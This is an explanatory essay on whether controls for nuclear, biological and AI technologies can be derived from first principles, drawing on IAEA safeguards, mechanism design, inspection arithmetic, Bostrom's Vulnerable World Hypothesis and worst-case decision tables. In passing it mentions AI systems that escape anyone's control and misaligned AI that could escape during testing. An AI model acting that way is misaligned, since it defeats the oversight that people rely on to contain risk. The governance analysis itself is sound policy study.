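# Can institutions for dangerous technologies be designed from first principles?

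## What is the dispute about?

Nuclear technology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) do a great deal of good, but each could kill very large numbers of people through an attack or an accident. Governments, scientists and companies try to prevent this with treaties, inspectors, export licences, laboratory rules and safety tests. The people who design these controls disagree about how much of the design can be worked out from general principles. Some hold that good institutions can be derived from facts that are true everywhere: people respond to incentives, they make mistakes, and a few of them cheat. Others hold that the right controls depend on facts about the technology, such as who can obtain it and how much a second copy costs.

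A short discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who debate how to do the most good, illustrates the disagreement. It concerns institution design for "exponential technology", a loose name for technology whose power multiplies year after year. The participants discuss the objection that first-principles design is intractable and "misses important situation-specific details". One commenter finds this compelling and argues that the tools that can keep a technology safe depend on its nature, how accessible or hard to replicate it is, the political and economic systems around it, and the incentives to deploy it. Regulation also tends to reduce freedom, efficiency or fairness, and it is hard to judge whether it is worth doing so without a particular technology in mind. The commenter still thinks it is worthwhile to look for practices that would work even if all of these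 things turned out as badly as possible. Another reply discusses one person's attempt at a design, which ran into some of the same problems. Its writer concludes that people probably won't build perfect institutions on the first try, even for AI.

A person can consistently accept the objection and still want general practices, depending on which part of an institution they mean. Making that clear requires defining the terms carefully.

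In this dispute, an institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that make, monitor and enforce them. The essay *The Future and Its Friends* emphasizes the people, describing the institution of Congress as everyone who works inside the Capitol, with their rules, habits and rituals, rather than the building itself. It argues that all institutions are "technologically contingent" because they rest on rarely stated assumptions about what is easy and what is hard, and technology keeps changing both.

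First-principles design means deriving an institution from general premises about incentives, information and error, without relying on facts about one technology. The closest equivalent in economics is mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. *A complexity perspective on institutional design* argues that the designer must predict both how individuals will behave and what their combined behaviour will produce. According to the article, faster adaptation and denser connections make this harder, but mechanism design should still help produce robust, adaptive institutions.

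An institution is robust if it performs acceptably across a stated range of conditions, so a claim of robustness is meaningless without that range. For example, a system of inspections might be robust to dishonest governments but useless against a weapon that leaves nothing to inspect.

### Function, tool and parameter

A function is something an institution must achieve, such as detecting violations. A tool is a means of achieving it, such as inspection. A parameter is a setting of the tool, such as how often inspections take place.

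Nuclear safeguards show how differently an institution's objectives, measures and parameters depend on the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its safeguards glossary lists "to detect any diversion" of declared material as one objective. The measures that serve this objective include inspection, accounting for the material, and checking that a plant matches its declared design. The glossary explicitly defines the frequency of inspection as a parameter.

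The numbers come from physics and chemistry. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An inspector who came once a year would usually discover missing plutonium metal long after the parts were ready, but might discover missing low-enriched uranium before they were ready.

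We can predict without any knowledge of plutonium that rivals who sign an agreement will want some way to catch cheating, but no one could derive a figure like "seven to ten days" from a theory of incentives. People mainly disagree about the tools. Inspection, for example, looks general, but it requires something that an inspector can find, count or measure.

Details can matter even within one technology. Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed criteria that fixed the frequency and intensity of checks by type of facility and by the kind and amount of material. The criteria rested on the deliberately pessimistic premise that the agency could not rule out that any given state had the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. In the early 2000s the agency began to write separate approaches for individual states, and from 2011 it made more systematic use of six factors particular to each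 state, including its technical capabilities, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's past experience there. The checks kept the same function, but the agency adjusted their frequency and intensity to each state's circumstances.

### Three views

The blueprint view is that one institutional design suits all dangerous technologies. Hardly anyone defends it in that pure form, but some proposals come close. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which seeks international control over the computing power behind AI, takes the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as its strongest precedents for enforceable commitments, technical inspections and international oversight. It would copy those regimes' tools as well as their functions. The blueprint view would be weakened if the same design, with similar money and political will behind it, worked for one technology and failed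 for another because of some property of the technology. Its defenders could correctly reply that both institutions still had to detect violations, but that would show only that the institutions shared some functions, and nobody can design an institution from a list of functions alone.

On the conditional view, general rules exist, but the tool they recommend depends on the technology's features. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several proposals that come close to this view. They combine selected functions and lessons from the IAEA, the climate science panel IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and the civil aviation body ICAO for use in AI governance. They are not full examples of the view, because choosing parts is different from having a rule for which parts to choose. The view would be undermined if two technologies matched on every feature in the rule and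 still needed different tools. It could also fail if every new technology forced its defenders to add another feature to the list, since they would end up with one entry per technology instead of a general rule.

The case-by-case view holds that there are no useful general rules and that designers must work out each technology from its own facts. The forum objection would lead to this view if taken to its extreme, though the commenter does not take it that far. It would count against this view if someone drew a rule from older technologies, applied it to a new one before the results were in, and picked a control that worked. This would have to happen several times, since one success might be luck.

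*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear and with chemical and biological arms control on eight dimensions, and finds AI in the worst position on all eight. The comparison needs a common set of dimensions that matter for every technology, which is what the conditional view proposes, even though the finding can sound like a case for treating AI as unique.

There are few historical cases, and politics makes them hard to interpret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that a working group on strengthening the treaty against biological weapons began drafting concrete text in 2025, but procedural deadlock then kept it from adopting a final substantive report. A defender of the conditional view might blame the nature of biology, which makes a strong treaty hard to write, but poor diplomatic conditions that year could equally explain the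 outcome.

The dispute matters more if designers cannot wait and see. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they cannot, because if AI starts to speed up its own development, there will be no time for slow trial and error, and some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and the institutions that govern them, and cites a similar warning from June 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, gives an older reason to design institutions for more than AI. He thought the control of AI was well worth solving, but held that solving it only delays an inevitable need for global coordination. If he is right, an institution that fits AI alone will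 not fully meet that need.

But speed does not show that a general design would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Supporters of first-principles design are betting that the risk of entrenching bad measures is manageable.

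### The three technologies

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. One weapon can destroy a city. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI put the total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Fissile material is the scarce input because it takes large and costly plants to make, though world stocks in 2025 came to about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone amounts to some 70,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. But people can weigh, seal and guard fissile material because it is solid and kept in known kinds of places. This control depends on a lucky fact about physics that can't be derived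 from general premises about incentives.

Biological weapons consist of bacteria, viruses or toxins together with some means of spreading them. Infectious agents are especially dangerous because they multiply, so a small release can become an epidemic. International law forbids these weapons, and 190 states belong to the main treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, but there is no comparable list of who holds the technology underlying biological weapons. Universities, hospitals, companies and state laboratories all work with pathogens. The work requires biological samples or genetic data, laboratory equipment and trained people, most of which ordinary medicine also needs. Rules can easily miss some of this work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that an American biosafety policy binds only institutions that accept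 grants from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, while significant pathogen research happens outside government-supported institutions. SIPRI adds that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making the life sciences more accessible.

Concerns about AI mostly involve general-purpose systems, which learn from very large amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including systems that escape anyone's control) and harms from widespread use, such as lost jobs. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so the three technologies are not entirely separate problems. Building a leading system requires data, specialised staff and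 a great deal of computing power, which by late 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a sum few organisations can pay.

Copying a trained AI model means copying a file of numbers, called its weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can still cut off access. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema. A similar order would not affect copies of an open-weight model already on other people's computers.

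### Dual use

All three technologies are dual-use in the older sense that they have both civilian and military applications. Writers on biology and AI often use the term more broadly, to mean that the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the standard example: a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. A rule that closed off the field would prevent both discoveries.

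Dual use is a matter of degree, and much depends on whether an observer can tell the permitted use from the forbidden one. This is easiest with nuclear material. Civilian power plants use low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA sets the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20 per cent uranium-235, so a measurement can show which side a sample is on. The use of buildings and equipment is harder to classify. The IAEA's own example of misuse is a state that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor and takes plutonium out, and SIPRI counts every state with a civilian nuclear industry as capable of producing fissile material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, therefore keeps one list for nuclear material, reactors and equipment made especially for nuclear plants, and another for dual-use goods that could make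 a major contribution to a bomb.

Biology has no numerical threshold like the 20 per cent enrichment level that defines highly enriched uranium. Under American policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could use to cause serious harm, scientists must judge whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will yield a more infectious pathogen. This is a forecast, and two careful laboratories may disagree. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues for rules that leave much less to local judgement.

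On AI, *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes furthest, calling civilian and military research completely inseparable and saying that restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". This is persuasive for general-purpose models, because a model that can write working software can also write malware, but much less so for finished weapons. For a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, separately from civilian AI. A ban on such weapons could at least define what it covers. Checking compliance would be harder, because an inspector can recognise an armed drone on sight but cannot tell from the outside whether its software requires a person's approval to fire.

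## What can be worked out without knowing the technology?

A designer can know a good deal about the people who will handle plutonium, viruses or software without knowing anything about the technologies themselves. Those people know things that the authorities do not, most of them look after their own interests, and some will lie if they benefit from it. The case for first-principles design depends on how much follows from these facts. Economists have studied this question for decades, and some of their results are theorems, which hold for any technology that meets the assumptions.

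### Rules for people with secrets

Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for laying the foundations of mechanism design. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it, whereas ordinary game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. Finding such rules is difficult mainly because the participants have private information. Hurwicz pictured an institution as a system in which each participant sends a message and a fixed rule turns the messages into a decision. A rule is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly.

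Suppose a regulator wants to require expensive containment only in laboratories that run dangerous experiments. Each laboratory knows how dangerous its own work is, but the regulator does not. If the regulator asks, and imposes containment on every laboratory that answers "dangerous", they all have a reason to answer "safe". The regulator has to change that incentive. It could check some of the laboratories that answered "safe" and punish those that lied, or it could pay for containment at those that answered "dangerous". This reasoning doesn't depend on biology, and it applies equally to reactor operators and AI companies.

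There are endless possible schemes of this kind, but the revelation principle, which Myerson did much to generalise, makes the search manageable. It concerns equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently on their own, and "direct" mechanisms, in which participants simply report their private information. For any equilibrium of any institution, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium where everyone reports honestly and the outcome is the same. To see why, suppose that laboratories lie to an institution in ways that suit them. Now add a trusted intermediary who asks each laboratory for the truth and then tells the institution whatever lie that laboratory would have told. No laboratory can gain by misleading the intermediary, who already tells the lie that suits it best.

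The revelation principle lets a designer prove that some goals are impossible without checking every conceivable institution, because if no honest-reporting scheme can reach a goal, no institution can reach it under the same assumptions. But the principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. The same rules may have others, in which each laboratory lies because it expects the rest to lie. Maskin found conditions under which a designer can make every equilibrium lead to an acceptable outcome. The proof of the principle also assumes an intermediary who uses the reports only as promised. Before a government told an international body where its secret facilities were, it would have to believe that the list would never reach its enemies.

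To apply the theory, a designer has to supply:

- the participants;
- the outcomes and actions open to them;
- the private information that each might hold;
- how much each would value every outcome, given that information;
- what each believes about the others;
- the goal, and some power to enforce the rules.

None of these mentions a technology, but the technology affects most of them. For example, a designer can list the nine states that have nuclear weapons but not everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model.

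### Wilson's criticism

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson, who studied and designed auctions, objected that this kind of theory assumes participants know too much about one another. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rules of an auction might be common knowledge, but textbook models also treated the probabilities each bidder assigns to the others' private information as common knowledge.

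Two kinds of auction show why it matters whether a rule depends on what participants believe about each other. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the winner pays what they bid. A bidder who thinks the prize is worth 60 should bid less than that, but how much less depends on what they believe about their rival. If there are two bidders, and it is common knowledge that each one's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best bid is 30. If the bidder has reason to think that the rival will offer 40, bidding 30 is a mistake, because a bid just above 40 would win at a profit. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the losing bid, and the best bid is 60 whatever the rival does, so the bidder doesn't need correct beliefs about the rival. Bidding more than 60 could only change the result by winning the prize for more than it is worth, and bidding less could only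 change it by losing a prize that would have sold for less than 60.

Economists came to call the preference for rules like this the Wilson doctrine. Wilson agreed with its spirit but was surprised to be credited with it. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) accept the criticism that the literature, in their words, "assumes too much common knowledge of the environment", and they try to repair the theory. In the usual models, a person's interests determine their beliefs about everyone else. Bergemann and Morris allow people with the same interests to hold very different beliefs about others, including about what others believe.

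Bergemann and Morris compare two standards of honesty. Under the interim standard, honesty is a participant's best choice on average, given what that participant believes. Under the ex post standard, honesty would still be the best choice if the participant learned everyone else's information, as long as the others were honest too. The ex post standard is stricter and does not depend on beliefs. They prove that in what they call separable environments, a designer who wants the interim standard to hold for all possible beliefs must also meet the ex post standard. These environments include any case where the designer wants one definite outcome for each state of affairs, and cases where the participants value money in a simple additive way and the designer can set payments freely. The result does not hold in general, and it fails in some cases where the payments must balance.

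This is encouraging for dangerous technologies, up to a point. A designer cannot know exactly what rival governments suspect each other of. In many settings, the designer can ignore these suspicions and look for rules that make honesty each government's best choice, whatever it suspects of the others. But the exception for balanced payments could matter, because a treaty among rivals seldom has an outsider to fund the payments, so whatever one member receives, another has to give up.

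This robustness also covers only what people believe about each other. It does not cover what they can do, what they want, or whether an inspector can find anything, and these are the things that vary most from one technology to another.

### How often must an inspector come?

A short calculation shows what general reasoning can deliver here. Suppose that a violator gains g if nobody detects the violation and loses F if somebody does. Call the probability of detection q. The violator can then expect

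(1 − q) × g − q × F

while someone who obeys gets zero. Violation stops paying once this expression is zero or less, which means

q ≥ g / (g + F).

If the gain g is 10 and the penalty F is 100, the chance of detection q must be at least 10/110, or about 0.091. A chance this low is enough because the penalty is ten times the gain.

Detection requires an inspection to take place and the inspector to find the violation, so q is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection succeeds. If an inspection catches a violation 90 per cent of the time, the inspectorate can reach the q of 0.091 needed for deterrence by visiting about 10 per cent of sites (0.091/0.9). If an inspection catches only 5 per cent of violations, the required rate is about 182 per cent, which is impossible. The formula applies equally to a uranium plant and a building full of servers, but whether inspection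 can work depends on the success rate, which cannot be derived from a theory of incentives.

A designer can get around this problem, but only with more facts about the technology. One way is to inspect every site twice. If each inspection misses 95 per cent of violations and the misses are independent, the two together will miss about 90 per cent, which just brings q up to the required level. The misses might be independent if each inspector opens one randomly chosen cabinet in twenty. But if inspectors fail because most violations leave nothing to see, the second visit will fail for the same reason as the first. So the designer also has to know why the success rate is low.

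Another way is to raise the penalty. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a heavy punishment can make up for a small chance of getting caught. If every site is inspected and inspections succeed 5 per cent of the time, F would have to be at least 19 times g, or 190 instead of 100. A rich company may be able to pay a fine that large, but a company cannot lose more than it has, and a powerful state may refuse to pay.

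The gain matters as much as the penalty. If early use of a technology is worth 1,000 to its owner and F stays at 100, the required q rises to about 0.91. Inspectors who still catch 90 per cent of violations would then have to inspect 101 per cent of sites, which is impossible.

So far we have assumed that the inspectorate keeps to its schedule, but inspectors respond to incentives too. If a visit costs the inspectorate 1, a successful catch is worth 50 to it, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of the violators they visit, then visits cover their cost only if at least one site in 45 is breaking the rules. Effective deterrence pushes violations below that level. An inspectorate that considers only its own budget will then cut its visits, and breaking the rules will become worthwhile again, so someone outside the inspectorate has to hold it to the schedule.

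Inspectors also accuse innocent people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and inspectors visit every site, catch 90 per cent of violators and wrongly accuse 2 per cent of everyone else. They will accuse 9 guilty operators and about 20 innocent ones. Punishing all 29 would be unjust and would weaken deterrence, since an operator who may be punished anyway has less reason to obey. If honest operators face a 2 per cent risk of losing F, the q needed to deter them from cheating rises from 0.091 to about 0.109. The institution therefore needs a way to review accusations before acting on them, whatever the technology.

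### A derivation from catastrophe

Deterrence does not work on a violator who does not care about the penalty. In the calculation, F is then effectively zero and q has to be 1, so detection must be certain. It must also come before the act, since punishing the culprit afterwards achieves nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), builds an argument about institutions around people like this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main illustration is "easy nukes". Physicists in the early 1930s did not know that the material for a bomb would be so hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough,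 any bright science student could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

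The three features of the default condition are facts about people and governments. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. There is also no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

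Bostrom then sorts the possible dangers by how they turn these features into a disaster. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, mass destruction becomes so easy that the residual is enough to cause it. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, as in a "safe first strike", where only the nuclear power that attacks first survives. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little harm that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, nobody intends harm and coordination would not help, because everyone misjudges a hidden risk. He cites the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the calculated 6 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

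He then argues by elimination. Disaster follows only if development continues and the default condition persists, so in principle changing either could prevent it. Stopping development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones is worthwhile, but it only delays disaster if the protection never arrives.

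Changing people's motives does little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Halving a number changes it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the halving makes a difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today.

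More specific remedies fail as general solutions. If a discovery is kept secret, other scientists will make it again. Restricting materials is useless if the materials are glass and batteries. Deterrence does not work on the residual, the people who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. This leaves the other two features of the default condition, weak policing and weak global governance. Against easy nukes, states would need "preventive policing" good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Against a safe first strike, they would need global governance strong enough to bind great powers. A pathogen that one person could use to kill billions would require both, because a single state that declined to police its citizens would endanger everyone.

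The policing could be extreme. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason to develop the capacity in advance, since there might be only hours or days of warning before an attack. He mostly leaves aside the other reasons that would have to be weighed against this one, and he does not conclude that anyone should build the system.

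The elimination is persuasive as an argument about what would protect civilisation against black balls of every kind. Someone could accept all of its premises and still prefer to guard against the few that look most likely. Bostrom allows for this and suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, and a small number of closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order so that nobody needed a machine of their own. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on knowledge of biotechnology that he could not have derived from the urn metaphor.

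### Objections to the premises

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, questions whether a dangerous invention, a black ball in the urn of possible technologies, stays dangerous. Vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could neutralize an engineered pathogen as reliably as policing could. If every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, he argues, faster and broader research makes the world safer. In his simplest case, the urn holds one danger and one antidote. People who draw one ball at a time get the danger first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they never face it without the antidote.

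The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the antidotes exist. Tabarrok infers this from the large number of beneficial inventions and from the premise that a fully developed civilisation would be stable. Bostrom considers the opposite possibility, that destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity. The model also assumes that discovering an antidote is enough to protect people. But a new vaccine protects nobody until factories make it and clinics administer it, and a pathogen can spread in the meantime.

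The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn. He argues that engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the possibilities and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares Bostrom to a motorist who despairs of a broken car because it has thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows which groups of parts tend to fail. Ćirković concedes that we are far from having a comprehensive map, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. Bostrom partly allows for his view, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, which represents how dangerous they are. A successful map would help people who want to design controls around the facts of each technology, because it would supply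 those facts.

Whether a technology is a black ball may depend on its surroundings. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of a pathogen, which may or may not start a pandemic depending on people's existing immunity. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example supports Bostrom's worry that a civilisation can be vulnerable without suspecting it. It also shows that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a technology is a black ball. Nielsen contrasts the Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such dangerous capabilities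 are extremely unlikely even if governance stays as weak as it is now, and he sees a continuum between the two. People place themselves on it largely by intuitions from their own training, which are a weak basis for deciding whether to have a world government.

The classification may also omit catastrophes that come from interacting failures instead of one identifiable danger. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses the possibility that a certain type of complexity makes a civilisation fragile in this way. A police force that looks for people preparing attacks would not prevent such a catastrophe, because nobody would be planning it.

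### Objections to the cure

Tabarrok's strongest argument is that the government doing the policing could itself be dangerous. States have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. By Tabarrok's figures, the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's people, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. A world state would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back any technology that threatened its position, and keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it. National governments already have the authority to stop subsidising fossil fuels, yet most of them spend billions on the subsidies.

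This objection is hard to dismiss because it uses the same premises as mechanism design. Bostrom writes that under effective global governance the solution to the problem of a safe first strike "becomes trivial", since the authority would prohibit it. But the people in that authority would have their own interests and secrets, and any derivation that begins with self-interest has to apply it to them as well.

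In reply, Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance so that it works only if several independent parties give permission, and so that each official sees only the information needed for a decision. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one that governments would build in a panic after an attack. Nielsen takes the idea further with "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or effective competition, because this means obvious improvements remain untried. Neither has produced a working design, and Bostrom admits that the chances of success need further study.

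Oppression might create more of the people whom the surveillance is supposed to catch. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for how many people react this way. And if Bostrom's estimate about halving the residual is right, doubling the residual should raise the risk of a Type-1 disaster by a similarly modest amount. The effect could matter more while a weapon still requires rare skills, because a few embittered specialists might then make up most of the danger.

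Another worry is who would be in charge. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that measures to secure "humanity" may in practice serve the dominant powers, which get to decide what humanity is and what protecting it requires. Bostrom's own text gives some support to this warning. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be theoretically satisfactory. This arrangement would perform the function he derived, but few other states would agree to it, so a designer who needs their consent must address from the start who would rule.

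### Functions without tools

These arguments derive a short list of functions from minimal assumptions. Because people can hide what they do, an institution has to monitor them. Some will break any rule they can gain by breaking, so it needs sanctions. Some will ignore sanctions too, so it must also be able to stop them in time. Inspectors skimp and make mistakes, and rulers abuse their power, so someone independent has to review what they do. The designers have only guessed at g, F and the success rate of inspections, so the institution must be able to correct itself when those guesses are wrong.

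People who write technology-neutral rules tend to produce similar lists. *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, published on the blog dw2 in July 2026, gives a checklist for judging institutions of any kind. It includes independent scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, a preference for reversible decisions, and a burden of proof that grows with the possible harm. Almost all of the checklist describes functions, but at one point it has to distinguish between technologies. It requires evidence of safety at the design stage for dangerous pathogens and misaligned AI, because they could escape during a test.

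Every function likewise leaves the choice of tools open. Monitoring could mean visiting inspectors, sealed cameras, records of who buys what, rewards for informants or a surveillance tag worn around every person's neck. A sanction could be a fine, the loss of a licence, a trade embargo or a military strike. Correction is easy if the authorities can recall a faulty product, but very hard if the product is a file on a million computers. Even Bostrom, who goes further than anyone in deriving institutions from an abstract risk, makes the feasibility of surveillance depend on how long an attacker would need, how observable the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid.

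The mathematician John von Neumann expected something like this in a 1955 essay on surviving technology, which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes. "To ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable," he wrote, recommending patience, flexibility and intelligence instead. A designer who wants more than that could follow a minimax rule, assuming the worst about every unknown and choosing the institution whose worst result is least bad. But in the inspection example, assuming a success rate of 5 per cent only shows that occasional visits will fail. To find a control that would work, the designer has to ask what else about the violation someone could see, count or block.

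## Can one institution be made robust for any dangerous technology?

A designer who knows nothing about a future technology can still prepare for the worst, as the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has two precise rules for doing this. They apply when the designer can list what might happen but has no basis for estimating how likely each possibility is.

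### A table of losses

Suppose a government has to build one institution before it knows which of three technologies will arrive. Technology A needs scarce inputs, as a nuclear weapon does. Technology B is easy to copy. Technology C is useful and only mildly dangerous, so controls on it do harm mainly by preventing good uses.

The government could build input control, meaning licences and guards for materials and equipment. It could instead build social defences, such as vaccines and secure computer networks, which limit the harm after somebody misuses the technology, or a hybrid of the two. The losses in the table are invented, and they include both the harm from the technology and the burden of the controls.

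| Institution | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input control | 10 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Social defences | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Hybrid | 25 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

Under the minimax loss rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the designer picks the design with the smallest figure in the last column, which here is the hybrid at 45.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed using regret instead. An institution's regret for a technology is its loss minus the loss of the best institution for that technology. The lowest losses for A, B and C are 10, 30 and 10, so the regrets are as follows.

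| Institution | Regret on A | Regret on B | Regret on C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input control | 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Social defences | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hybrid | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the designer picks the institution with the smallest worst-case regret, which is again the hybrid. A single institution that is robust across a named range of technologies is about the best result possible for the blueprint view. But the hybrid is not the best choice for any of these technologies. A government that knew which one was coming could save 15 on A, 15 on B or 30 on C by building a different institution.

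The result is also fragile, because changing the hybrid's loss on technology C, the mildest on the list, can overturn it. Suppose ordinary users of C find it much harder to satisfy two sets of officials than one, and the hybrid's loss on C is 70 instead of 40. Its worst loss is now 70, so social defences win under minimax loss, with a worst loss of 60. The hybrid's worst regret is now 60, so it also loses under minimax regret, where input control and social defences tie at 50. Yet the hybrid works exactly as well as before against the two seriously dangerous technologies.

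If the designer removes C from the list, the hybrid is again the best choice under both rules. Removing B instead, with the original numbers, makes input control the best choice under both. If someone adds a technology D that causes a loss of 1,000 under every institution, every institution has the same worst loss, and minimax loss can't be used to choose between them. Adding D doesn't affect minimax regret, because no choice of institution would have prevented the loss. The worst case is therefore undefined until someone has listed the technologies, which takes some knowledge of technology.

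Both rules also ignore probabilities. A designer who thought A, B and C equally likely would expect to lose about 33 with social defences and about 37 with either of the others. In that case the hybrid is a form of insurance, which raises the expected loss slightly but prevents the largest losses.

A designer who takes the conditional view would instead wait until a technology arrives, then use input control if its inputs are scarce and social defences if they are not. With perfect judgement, this plan loses 10 on A, 30 on B and 10 on C. If the designer misjudges scarcity with probability e, the expected loss is 10 + 50e on A and 30 + 50e on B, compared with 25 and 45 for the hybrid, so the conditional plan does better on both as long as e is below 0.3. On C, the loss after a mistake is only 20, half the hybrid's loss.

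Waiting also has a downside, since inspectorates and vaccine factories take years to set up. A government that must commit before it learns anything may be right to build the hybrid. Worst-case reasoning therefore weakens the blueprint view but does not refute it, and it does not weaken the conditional view.

### Organisations that need opposite structures

In the table, a government can combine opposite approaches simply by choosing a hybrid, but combining them may not always be so easy. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies have requirements that no single organisation can meet.

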